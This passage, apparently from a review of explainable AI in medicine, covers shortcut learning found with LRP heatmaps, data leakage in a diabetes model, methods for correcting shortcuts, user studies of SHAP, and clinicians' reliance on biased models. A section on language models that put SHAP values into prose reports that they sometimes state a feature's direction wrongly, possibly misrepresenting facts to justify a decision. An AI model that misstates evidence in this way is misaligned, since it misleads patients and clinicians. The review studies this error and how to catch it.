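In another experiment, the researchers painted a square of 5 by 5 pixels into the top left corner of every cancer patch, in a colour close to the stain's. The square covered 25 of 40,000 pixels and was hardly visible in some images. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images with the same square, and its heatmaps highlighted the corner instead of the cells. A non-expert could have caught this from one heatmap, because questioning the corner's importance takes no medical knowledge. However, a coarse heatmap such as Grad-CAM's can miss a structure this small.

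The researchers also removed necrosis, or dead tissue, from the melanoma training data, as an annotator might if they thought it irrelevant to finding tumours. They then examined five larger images with necrotic areas. The average relevance was positive in half of these areas, as it would be for cancer. A network trained on data that included necrosis could tell it apart from tumour. A pathologist could see the mistake on one slide, but a non-expert would think the network had found a tumour in the red area.

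The researchers used 8,486 cells marked by a pathologist to measure how well positive relevance separated cancer cells from everything else. This led to an unplanned finding about the melanoma network, which did worse than the other two. They traced the difference to two of its five images, in which lymphocytes, immune cells that often gather in tumours, had faint positive relevance. Without those two images, the area under the curve was 0.94.

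A network that associates lymphocytes with cancer might raise a false alarm over inflamed healthy tissue. However, LRP's positive-only rule can also colour cells whose effects on the score cancel out, so the suspected association needs to be tested on tissue with many lymphocytes and no tumour. A non-expert would not have noticed the faint colour on the lymphocytes, and even the researchers needed thousands of hand-labelled cells to find it.

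### Brain outlines in Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, particularly the hippocampus, and changes the contrast between grey and white matter. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network that detects the disease on MRI scans uses these signs. They suspected that the network gets an easier clue from skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything around the brain from the scan.

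The researchers used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 people without the disease, matched for age and sex. They prepared the scans in eight ways: with or without skull-stripping, and either in the original grey values or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. The black-and-white versions keep the brain's shape but lose its texture. For each version, they trained the same small network up to 30 times, with different splits of the data and different starting weights.

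Accuracy averaged 71% on whole heads and 82% on skull-stripped brains. It was between 78% and 82% on stripped brains in black and white, so a network can do about as well with hardly any texture. The LRP heatmaps, which used the positive-only rule, highlighted the outline of the stripped brain. Heatmaps for black-and-white stripped brains correlated moderately with those for grey ones, at 0.51 to 0.58 on average. Heatmaps for whole heads had a correlation of at most 0.23 with those for the same grey stripped brains.

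Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping created a shortcut. Their retraining shows that a network can do without texture, but not that the outline is an artefact. Shrinkage also changes the brain's outline, and the researchers chose their thresholds to preserve signs of shrinkage in the black-and-white images. They also compared the heatmaps with one another rather than with a measure of the damage in each patient's brain. A more direct test would be to redraw the edge of the stripped brain on the same scans and see whether the network's diagnosis changes.

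A non-expert looking at one of these heatmaps would see red along the edge of a brain and have no reason to object. Even a radiologist would not suspect the software without comparing the versions.

### Recognising people by their walk

*Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to a network that identifies people, not diseases. Fifty-seven healthy people walked ten metres barefoot 20 times each while force plates and infrared cameras recorded the forces under their feet and the angles of their joints. One convolutional network identified the walker correctly 99.1% of the time from the forces alone.

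LRP assigned a relevance score to each point on each curve. For one participant, much of the relevance was at points where the ankle extends, late in the phase when the foot is on the ground. For a network that received only the forces, relevance was highest in the vertical force during the same phase. This agreement is a modest check on the explanation, since the two networks used different measurements of the same steps.

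Horst and colleagues suggest that clinicians could start from such a peculiarity when planning treatment, for instance by changing the strength of the muscles that extend the ankle. The study gives little support for this, because all the participants were healthy and the relevance shows what distinguishes one person from the other 56, not what is wrong with that person.

The high accuracy also points to a risk for medical studies. If researchers put some of a patient's steps in the training data and others in the test data, their network may seem excellent at detecting a disease when it has only recognised the patients. A heatmap is unlikely to reveal this problem, because ordinary parts of the walk, such as the movement of an ankle, can identify a person. Hägele and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their data by patient, as did Tinauer and colleagues.

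### A diabetes model with the answer among its inputs

Type 2 diabetes sometimes goes into remission after weight-loss surgery. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained 14 kinds of model to classify which of 233 patients were in remission, using 15 features. They defined remission as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) below 6.5% at least three months after stopping all diabetes drugs. But the features included current HbA1c and use of oral diabetes drugs. In the best model, SHAP ranked both among the most influential features, along with body mass index and weight change.

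This is data leakage, meaning the inputs contain part of the answer. By definition, patients who still take the drugs are not in remission, so a large SHAP bar for drug use is not evidence of who will recover. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge a "partial circularity" and recommend testing the models without drug use as an input. They recognised the problem from the definition of remission, not from the SHAP values, which show only that the model used the leaked information.

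They also trained models on seven features that they class as available before surgery or independent of the outcome. The best of these had an area under the ROC curve of 0.707, compared with 0.889 for the best model with all 15 features. Drug use is still among the seven features, so this drop does not measure the effect of the leak. The type of model that scored 0.707 had the same score with all 15 features. The figure of 0.889 comes from only 23 test patients.

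If the current HbA1c is an input, checking whether it is below 6.5% should reproduce nearly all the labels. A decision tree is built from such checks, yet it scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. Perhaps the recorded values were not the ones that determined the labels, or something went wrong in the analysis. The SHAP ranking does not reveal this discrepancy. The meaning of one of the top features is also unclear, since the paper calls it weight regain in one place and weight reduction in another.

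A patient or doctor who saw only the SHAP chart would probably have found it convincing, because blood sugar and diabetes drugs obviously matter in diabetes. If the chart had also shown the definition of remission, either could have spotted the overlap without training in machine learning.

SHAP values can also suggest relations worth testing. In Lundberg and colleagues' survey model, high blood pressure raised predicted risk more in younger people than in older people, a pattern that a single patient's waterfall plot would not reveal. The cause could be biological, or the older people in the survey could be unusually robust survivors. Researchers could check in another population whether the link between blood pressure and survival weakens with age, and whether treatment explains it.

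### Why familiar risk factors are weak evidence

Many papers report only that the SHAP values match what doctors already know. Zhou, Luo and Du (2026), in *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, trained models to detect a thickened left heart chamber from measurements of 11,692 electrocardiograms (ECGs). The best model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.986. Its largest SHAP values were for changes in the parts of the ECG where cardiologists look for this condition, which the paper presents as clinically meaningful.

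It is unsurprising that the model relied on the kind of measurements cardiologists use, because its labels came from cardiologists who had read the same ECGs. The model learned to reproduce their readings. Ultrasound or MRI would be needed to determine whether the patients' hearts were in fact thickened.

Age was also among the top five features for each of the three sets of measurements. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the known link between age and the condition. But patients with the condition averaged 66 years old and the others 52, so the model may just have learned the age difference between the two groups in this dataset. Retraining on groups of the same age would help distinguish these explanations.

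Agreement with medical knowledge is only weak evidence that a model is sound, because faulty models often show it too. Developers usually choose features that doctors consider relevant, so almost any ranking of them will look sensible. The diabetes model would have passed such a check because its leaked features are also well-known signs of diabetes. Suppose that 90% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones produce a ranking that doctors find plausible. A plausible ranking would then raise the probability that a model is sound from 50% to only 53%.

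### Sorting heatmaps into groups

A shortcut may affect only some images, so a developer could look at many sensible heatmaps before finding a suspicious one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a method that sorts heatmaps by similarity, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. SpRAy needs a heatmap for every image, which favours fast methods such as LRP. These need only one pass back through the network, according to *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2023).

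SpRAy can measure the similarity of two heatmaps with the formula

s = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between them and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. For a simplified example, take heatmaps with only two numbers, the relevance of the tissue and the relevance of a corner. Two heatmaps with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.89 if σ is 0.3. The first of them and a heatmap with the values (0.1, 0.9) have a similarity of only 0.0008.

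The method then connects each heatmap to its most similar neighbours. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing these connections to place each heatmap as a point in a low-dimensional space, where closely connected heatmaps lie near each other. A clustering program, or a person looking at a plot, divides the points into groups. Somebody then has to examine images from each group to find what they have in common. A person without medical training could see that the heatmaps in one group all have a red corner, but identifying a group that differs in tissue type would require a pathologist.

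### Separating the concepts within a region

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, is meant to show what a region contains as well as where it is. Like ordinary LRP, it passes relevance backwards through the network, but only through chosen channels, which are sets of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. This gives a separate heatmap for each chosen channel.

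Suppose the first hidden neuron in the two-input network from the LRP section responds to crowded nuclei and the second to pale stain. The basic rule gave these neurons relevances of 6 and −1.

| Relevance passes through | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowded nuclei only | 2 | 4 |
| Pale stain only | −2 | 1 |
| Both, as in ordinary LRP | 0 | 5 |

Patch x₁ has no colour on the ordinary heatmap, but the separate heatmaps show that its nuclei counted as evidence for a tumour and its stain counted as evidence against one.

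The channels in a real network are not labeled, so someone has to look at images in which a channel is important and decide what those images have in common. Delzer and Bender note that the approach assumes that channels, particularly in deeper layers, correspond to concepts people can understand. If one channel responds to both dark nuclei and ink, its heatmap doesn't show which of the two the model relied on.

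### Trying to repair the shortcuts

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that has learned a shortcut. They deliberately made the task hard by limiting the number of images and using shortcuts that usually matched the label. Two of their five datasets were medical.

One dataset contains images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. In one version, 98% of the healthy images came from one hospital and 98% of the cancer images from the other. Each of the two rare combinations of hospital and diagnosis made up ten of the 1,000 images for training and validation. The uncorrected network classified 99% of the validation images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, its accuracy was 55% overall and 9% in the worst group. In a milder version, the healthy images came equally from both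 hospitals and only the cancer images came mostly from one.

The other dataset has 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs that hold egg cells. Experts judge a follicle's stage by its layers of cells, but more mature follicles are also usually larger, and the network relied partly on size.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups in percent. Most of the methods require a group label for each image. The figures in brackets are for groups obtained with SpRAy from CRP heatmaps instead of the true groups.

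| Method | How it works | Metastases, strong shortcut | Metastases, milder shortcut | Follicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 63.2 | 81.8 (77.5) | 82.7 (76.1) |
| Group DRO | Retrains the network with extra weight on the groups it handles worst | 72.6 | 81.0 (77.0) | 79.2 (73.5) |
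| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut from the activations | 72.1 | 81.5 (76.5) | 76.6 (78.3) |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to the shortcut | 81.3 | 75.1 (75.8) | 79.8 (68.8) |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that exposed the shortcut | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC estimates the direction in which activations change when the shortcut is present, then sets every image's activations to the same value along that direction. For example, if the shortcut affects only the second of two activations, and images without the shortcut average 1 there, an image with activations of 3 and 4 ends up with 3 and 1. If a sign of the disease also affects the second activation, the correction removes that effect too.

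Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images so that the network's answer changes, and an expert then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If only the hospital's colour has changed, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions, but it did not help in the milder metastasis version, where accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%. Bender helped to devise CFKD. The study replaced the human expert with a network trained on balanced data, which included more examples of the rare combinations than the other methods had, and this may have given CFKD an advantage.

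SpRAy was the weakest part of the process. It produced consistently accurate groups only for artificial images of squares. In the strong metastasis version, it separated a few images with a black bar across them from the rest but missed the difference in colour between hospitals. That column therefore has no figures in brackets. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand on plots after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. Even clear heatmaps did not reliably lead to good groups.

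A non-expert could not have found either medical shortcut from a single heatmap. The colour that identifies the hospital is in the same pixels as the cells, and a network judging a follicle's size would use the same region as one judging its layers. A heatmap with red on the cells or the follicle would therefore be equally consistent with a sound network and a faulty one.

It was also hard to tell whether a correction had worked. In the metastasis datasets, each rare group had only two validation images, so a network could get both right by chance and look repaired. The follicle dataset had more, but when SpRAy supplied the groups, the validation results for RR-ClArC were not meaningfully related to the test results, and the version the researchers selected did worse than the uncorrected network. A few dozen more images of the rare combinations would probably help a hospital in this position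 more than a better correction method.

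## What clinicians and patients understand

A non-expert looking at a single chart or heatmap would have missed most of the faults in the previous section. Researchers use three easily confused measures of what people take from an explanation. They test whether people can read it, ask how well people feel they understand it, and test whether people know what its values mean. In the sepsis chart from the opening example, a reader can name lactate as the most important feature by finding the longest bar. It is harder to know that "+14" is lactate's share of the difference from the average risk, not the effect of lowering lactate. Only one of the studies below directly tested whether people knew what such values mean.

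### A cancer-risk tool and two kinds of reader

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used all three measures. They explained predictions from QCancer, a British tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from features such as age, smoking and symptoms. They analysed data from 94 members of the public, who stood in for patients, and 69 medical students, who stood in for clinicians.

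The participants read about invented patients with possible cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. One was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, whose predicted risk was 31.9%. Everyone saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two other patients, half the participants saw charts from a simpler method called Occlusion-1 and half read its results as text. Occlusion-1 changes one feature at a time to a baseline value and measures how much the predicted risk changes.

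Both methods used the same baseline, a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker of the patient's sex. The SHAP values therefore split the difference between the patient's predicted risk and that person's among the input features. Ordinary SHAP charts use the average prediction over a background group as the baseline. Readers may find those charts harder to understand, because a background group is probably harder to imagine than a healthy person.

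Most participants could find the top feature. Among the public, 72% named it correctly for at least three of their four patients, and 86% of the students did. (Rago and colleagues had already excluded five members of the public who got all four wrong.)

Participants then had to pick the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options. For SHAP, it was roughly "a representative importance relative to the baseline, based on different combinations of the other features". For Occlusion-1, it was the change in predicted risk when the feature takes its baseline value. Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

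| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two methods in either group. These scores are poor, given that a similar description had appeared above each chart on the previous page. But the test was also rather harsh on SHAP, because one of the wrong options, "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is close to what a SHAP value is. Some people who failed may have had an adequate idea of what the number meant. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too difficult.

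The participants felt they understood more than this. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 5.6 and the students rated theirs at 6.2. For the Occlusion-1 text, the ratings were 6.6 from the public and 6.7 from the students, both reliably higher than for SHAP. The Occlusion-1 charts were not rated reliably higher than SHAP. The groups differed on trust. The public said they trusted the text more than the SHAP charts, whereas the students said this of the Occlusion-1 charts.

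Rago and colleagues infer that format often matters more than content. That seems plausible, but they did not test SHAP as text because they saw no easy and representative way to describe it, so the study can't show whether text would have made SHAP easier to understand. They also cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues, which found no correlation between how well intensive care doctors said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

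### The easier text does not add up

The text that participants found easiest has a weakness of its own. For the 65-year-old smoker, it listed six effects on the predicted risk:

| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Difficulty swallowing | +30.8 |
| Age 65 | +28.7 |
| Indigestion | +22.1 |
| Heavy smoking | +17.7 |
| Loss of appetite | +11.3 |
| Body mass index of 30.6 | −2.2 |

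These add up to about 108 points, although the predicted risk was 31.9%. Each line is correct by itself. For example, without the difficulty swallowing, the model would have predicted a risk of 1.1%. The effects overlap because the features interact.

The first lactate model from the SHAP section shows how this happens. It predicts 45% for the patient, 15% without the high lactate and 20% without the low blood pressure, so Occlusion-1 gives lactate 30 points and blood pressure 25. These add up to 55 points, but removing both findings lowers the prediction by only 35. The totals differ because Occlusion-1 counts the whole 20-point interaction in both effects, whereas SHAP splits it between them.

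Occlusion-1 suits readers who want to know how the prediction would change if one finding were different, which a SHAP bar does not show, but not readers who want to know how much of the risk comes from smoking. The text's statement that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%" also did not make clear that the figure was in percentage points, so a patient could read it as a rise of about a third.

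### What clinicians say they prefer

Clinicians usually prefer SHAP to the alternatives researchers show them, even when they are unsure what its numbers mean. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. They showed everyone the same patient, for whom a model had used seven laboratory values to predict a high risk of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. The prediction came with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table with three counterfactuals, and a rule that used two laboratory values, produced by a method called Anchors. Anchors looks for a few conditions that are enough for the model to make a particular prediction, much like the sufficient sets described earlier.

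Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and ten ranked Anchors last. They liked how quickly they could read the SHAP bars. Most found the Anchors rule too simple, and the internist said they "already knew that". Opinions on the counterfactuals varied more. Some participants found them useful for exploring "what if" questions, but seven found the table slow to read.

Seven participants were unsure about the SHAP values, including what the axis and its units meant. Six read the three rows of counterfactuals as the same patient at three points in time, perhaps because doctors often see laboratory results in similar tables. Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion about SHAP, and conclude that clinicians need a practical rather than technical understanding of the method. But they did not test whether the clinicians could then say what a bar meant,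 and Rago and colleagues' participants had a written explanation above every chart.

Some of the praise for SHAP is also a reason for concern. Nine participants liked what the chart revealed about the model's accuracy, but a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy. Ten said that the chart agreed with their own judgement, which is weak evidence that a model is sound. One cardiologist would consider the chart when deciding medication doses, but the bars don't show what treatment would achieve. Another warned that a counterfactual row with higher haemoglobin might lead someone to give an inappropriate transfusion. A long SHAP bar for haemoglobin could lead to the same mistake.

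The study was small and used one example of each explanation. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and introduced each explanation before asking about it, and an interviewer had helped to develop the prototype. Haas and colleagues mention that clinicians also favoured SHAP in 11 similar interviews by another group. That group warned that SHAP can give a false sense of understanding and reinforce what a doctor already believes.

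### Preferences differ between specialties

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, to review ten real COVID-19 cases each. For each case, they saw predictions of whether the patient needed to be in hospital, with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from the AraucanaXAI method, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic links between features). They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide.

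SHAP scored highest on both. Infectious disease specialists chose it as the most suitable explanation in 72% of their reviews. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Clinicians who reviewed the same patients often gave different ratings, so a hospital can't assume one format will suit all its staff.

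The Bayesian network did worst, although it was the only one of the three that needed no post hoc explanation. Doctors can find a model hard to read even when its workings are open to inspection. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that their training video may not have explained the network well enough.

SHAP may appeal to clinicians partly because its charts are quick to read. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each tree. But clinicians who read the charts quickly may not read them critically. The ten clinicians agreed with the model in 86% of reviews, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong.

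A different SHAP plot, the force plot, was less successful in an Irish clinic for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) showed the clinic's staff a tool that estimates a patient's risk of poor quality of life from three features. The tool used a force plot, which puts all the SHAP values end to end on one line, with pink segments that raise the prediction and blue ones that lower it.

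Only eight of the 28 staff answered the survey. All eight wanted explanations with predictions, and seven would not use a tool without them, but their answers showed some uncertainty about this tool. Antoniadi and colleagues replaced the force plot with a bar chart and a written description of each feature's effect. The survey covered only the old version, so it doesn't show whether the new one is easier to understand.

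### Two explanations of the same alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, examined how clinicians react to the disagreement problem, in which two methods explain the same prediction differently. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates.

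Each clinician saw two patients for whom the tool had correctly predicted deterioration. Each prediction appeared with the three main factors according to "Method 1" and the three according to "Method 2". For one patient, the vital sign that later triggered the alarm was first on Method 1's list and missing from Method 2's. For the other patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

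Most of the clinicians said an alert would prompt them to examine the patient regardless of the explanation, and three said different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. However, some did care which factors they saw. A senior doctor preferred one method because it matched what they believed about the patient, and another said information out of context could make a doctor less certain.

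The clinicians' tolerance makes sense for an alert that sends someone to the bedside, where a wrong reason does little harm if the warning is right. It may not extend to a tool whose explanation influences the choice of drug. The clinicians also saw only correct alerts, so the study can't show whether conflicting explanations would help them notice a false alert. Because the scenarios did not name the methods, the results are not evidence about SHAP in particular.

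### Lay readers and images of the gut

Most of these studies used tables of features. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human Decision-Support System in Medical Domain* (Knapič, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of images. It asked 60 people without medical training to recognise bleeding in pictures from a capsule camera that patients swallow. Each group of 20 saw explanations from one method. LIME and Contextual Importance and Utility (CIU) outlined the areas that supported the answer, while SHAP coloured supporting areas green and opposing areas red.

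The participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 5 and said whether they understood the explanations. They also judged the correctness of 12 further explanations, five of which were incorrect.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP | CIU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.75 |
| Said they understood | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Explanations judged correctly, out of 12 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
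| Minutes to finish the study | 16 | 23 | 16 |

Here too, people's confidence exceeded their performance. The SHAP group scored only a little better than the 7 out of 12 that someone would get by calling every explanation correct, although 80% of its members said they understood. SHAP also took significantly longer than either alternative, perhaps because readers had to interpret two colours.

Knapič and colleagues present CIU as the best method, but one of them, Kary Främling, invented it. Its lead over SHAP in judging explanations was not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test (p = 0.07). The participants were mostly young, with degrees in science or technology, so typical patients might find all three methods harder to understand. The test also seems to have depended on whether the marked area looked plausible rather than whether the explanation was faithful to the model.

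None of the user studies described here showed people an LRP heatmap, and Bergomi and colleagues list LRP among the methods they left out. The closest evidence is on other heatmaps, from a survey Haas and colleagues describe in which 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, compared Grad-CAM and LIME on chest X-rays. The clinicians found the two about equally easy to understand but generally preferred Grad-CAM.

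These results do not transfer easily to LRP, whose maps are finer and often have negative values. Researchers could usefully test pathologists' understanding of LRP by showing them a heatmap with a legend and asking whether a blue area must be healthy tissue and whether two equally red slides must have equal scores. Both answers are no, but a pathologist who could point to the reddest nuclei might still get them wrong.

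### Aids to understanding

Readers have asked for several additions to these explanations, and researchers have tried some of them. The evidence is mostly about preferences.

| Addition | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Rago and colleagues' participants felt they understood it better than SHAP charts, but the text described Occlusion-1. Knapič and colleagues' users wanted text alongside images. |
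| Normal ranges | Participants in the interviews by Haas and colleagues asked for them. |
| A stated reference | Rago and colleagues printed the baseline value next to the patient's own, but did not test the effect of doing so. |
| Training | A brief explanation resolved the initial confusion about SHAP, according to Haas and colleagues. |
| Layered detail | Eight of the 15 clinicians in that study wanted several kinds of explanation, and seven of the 14 interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted short, optional ones. |

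Printed normal ranges would address a specific weakness of SHAP. On the earlier chart for the ward of patients in shock, they would show the doctor that a systolic pressure of 90 is low despite its blue bar. But they would also add a second reference point, so a reader may assume that the bar measures the distance from normal unless the chart also identifies the background group.

For the sepsis patient, a short text with these additions might read: "Predicted risk of death in hospital: 34%. Average for 1,000 earlier patients in this unit: 12%. Lactate contributed most to the difference. It was 5.0 (normal: below 2) and accounts for 14 of the 22 points. This describes the software's calculation, not the effect of treatment." Readers could open the full chart on request. This wording is invented, and none of the studies above tested what readers knew after seeing the same SHAP chart with or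 without such additions.

A cardiologist in Haas and colleagues' study said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". Rago and colleagues cite work by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text. A developer who asks readers which format they prefer may therefore choose the one they understand less well.

### Language models that put SHAP into words

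Developers have begun to use large language models to turn SHAP values into prose. They usually give the model the prediction and a table of SHAP values and ask for a short account. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* describes a system for predicting who will come back to an emergency department, in which the language model also receives the thresholds for low and high risk and statistics about the whole patient group, for instance that 35.5% use tobacco and 26.6% returned within 30 days. The model can then compare a patient with that group. However, if the SHAP values use a different background group, the prose and the SHAP values will refer to different averages.

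Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, combined SHAP with a language model to explain the detection of irregular heartbeats. In their study, 11 of the 12 cardiologists (91.7%) reported more trust in the system, but this does not show that they understood the reports or that the reports were right.

*NEURON* (2026) compared clinical narratives with plain SHAP output on criteria meant to reflect human needs. The narratives scored 0.81 overall and SHAP scored 0.56. The gap was wider, 0.79 to 0.27, on how well each helps a reader make sense of a prediction. The narratives also covered 94% of the SHAP values, weighted by size, but a narrative can mention a feature and still be wrong about whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

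*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) looked for such errors in accounts of decisions on credit and employment. The language models nearly always stated the predicted probability correctly, and the two most expensive models were the most faithful to the SHAP values. In 86% of the cases where a model got a feature's direction wrong, it presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. In the credit data, many of these errors involved facts that sound bad but had raised the person's chances, such as having no checking account. Either the language model had relied on its prior expectations instead of the SHAP values, or it had misrepresented the facts to justify the decision.

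The datasets were not medical, but the same kind of error could be especially harmful in medicine. In the pneumonia example, a language model trained on text that describes asthma as dangerous could report asthma's negative SHAP value as a raised risk. The explanation would look sensible, and a lung specialist would lose the one clue that the prediction model was flawed.

Software can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model reads the finished text and extracts each feature's rank, direction and, if given, value. A simple program without a language model compares these with the SHAP table and lists the mismatches. Another language model then looks up the correct entries and writes instructions for revising the text. The comparison is reliable, but the first model can make mistakes when it extracts the details. The check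 covers only rank, direction and value, so it would not catch a false claim that lowering a patient's lactate will lower her risk of dying.

*Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gives a language model only predicted probabilities and SHAP values, and instructs it not to add diagnoses, treatment recommendations or causal conclusions. The language model may not always follow these instructions, so they are a weaker safeguard than checking its output.

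*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review, goes further and proposes a text summary of what raises the risk and "what adjustments follow". According to the review, a waterfall plot is too demanding to read while a doctor is putting a patient under anaesthetic. It recommends basing the text on verified SHAP values and established clinical knowledge, and recording which of them each statement came from. That record would matter most for the adjustments, because a recommended treatment needs a source other than the SHAP values.

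## Whether the explanations improve clinical decisions

Explanations, whether charts, heatmaps or paragraphs, are supposed to help clinicians accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, compare this to debugging, with the doctor using the model's reasons to check whether its advice is appropriate. The argument assumes that clinicians can tell a good explanation from a bad one, that a bad explanation is a sign of a bad prediction, and that clinicians look at the explanation and let it affect what they do.

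A hypothetical example shows how much these assumptions matter. A model is right for 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone would be right 70% of the time. She follows the model unless its explanation looks bad, in which case she uses her own judgement. If the explanation looks bad for 15 of the 20 wrong predictions and 10 of the 80 right ones, she will be right for about 87 patients, more than she or the model would be alone. Now suppose the explanation looks bad for a quarter of the predictions, whether they are right or wrong. She still uses her own judgement for 25 patients, but she is right for only about 77 of the 100, fewer than if she had always followed the model.

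Researchers have to observe clinicians' decisions, including those made after the model has given a wrong answer, to find out which of these situations the clinicians are in. They cannot find this out by asking clinicians whether they trust an explained model.

### Relying too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. This definition works for a diagnosis but not for an estimate, which is rarely exactly right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore define over-reliance as relying on the model when its estimate is worse than the user's own, and under-reliance as not relying on it when its estimate is better.

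For example, suppose a pregnancy is 200 days along and a sonographer estimates 190. She under-relies on the model if it estimates 205 and she ignores it, and over-relies if it estimates 185 and she moves towards its estimate.

Several studies measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 100% and settles on 70%, she has moved 30 of the 60 percentage points toward the model's estimate, a weight of advice of 0.5. A high weight is good only when the advice is right, so an experiment that includes only correct advice can show that explanations increase reliance, but not whether they increase over-reliance.

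### Biased models and chest X-rays

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment described here, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the chest X-ray.

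Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could have no effect, or they could prevent more than half of the harm from the biased models. A trial would need roughly nine times as many clinicians to reliably detect a benefit of 2.3 points. With the ordinary model, the heatmaps seemed to add 1.5 points, but the confidence intervals for the two groups overlap heavily.

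Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The bad predictions in this experiment therefore came with bad explanations that could have warned clinicians, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. To recognise the bias, a clinician had to see that the colour was on bone, work out that bone density indicated the patient's age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. That is difficult for someone who is also reading a case history and laboratory results.

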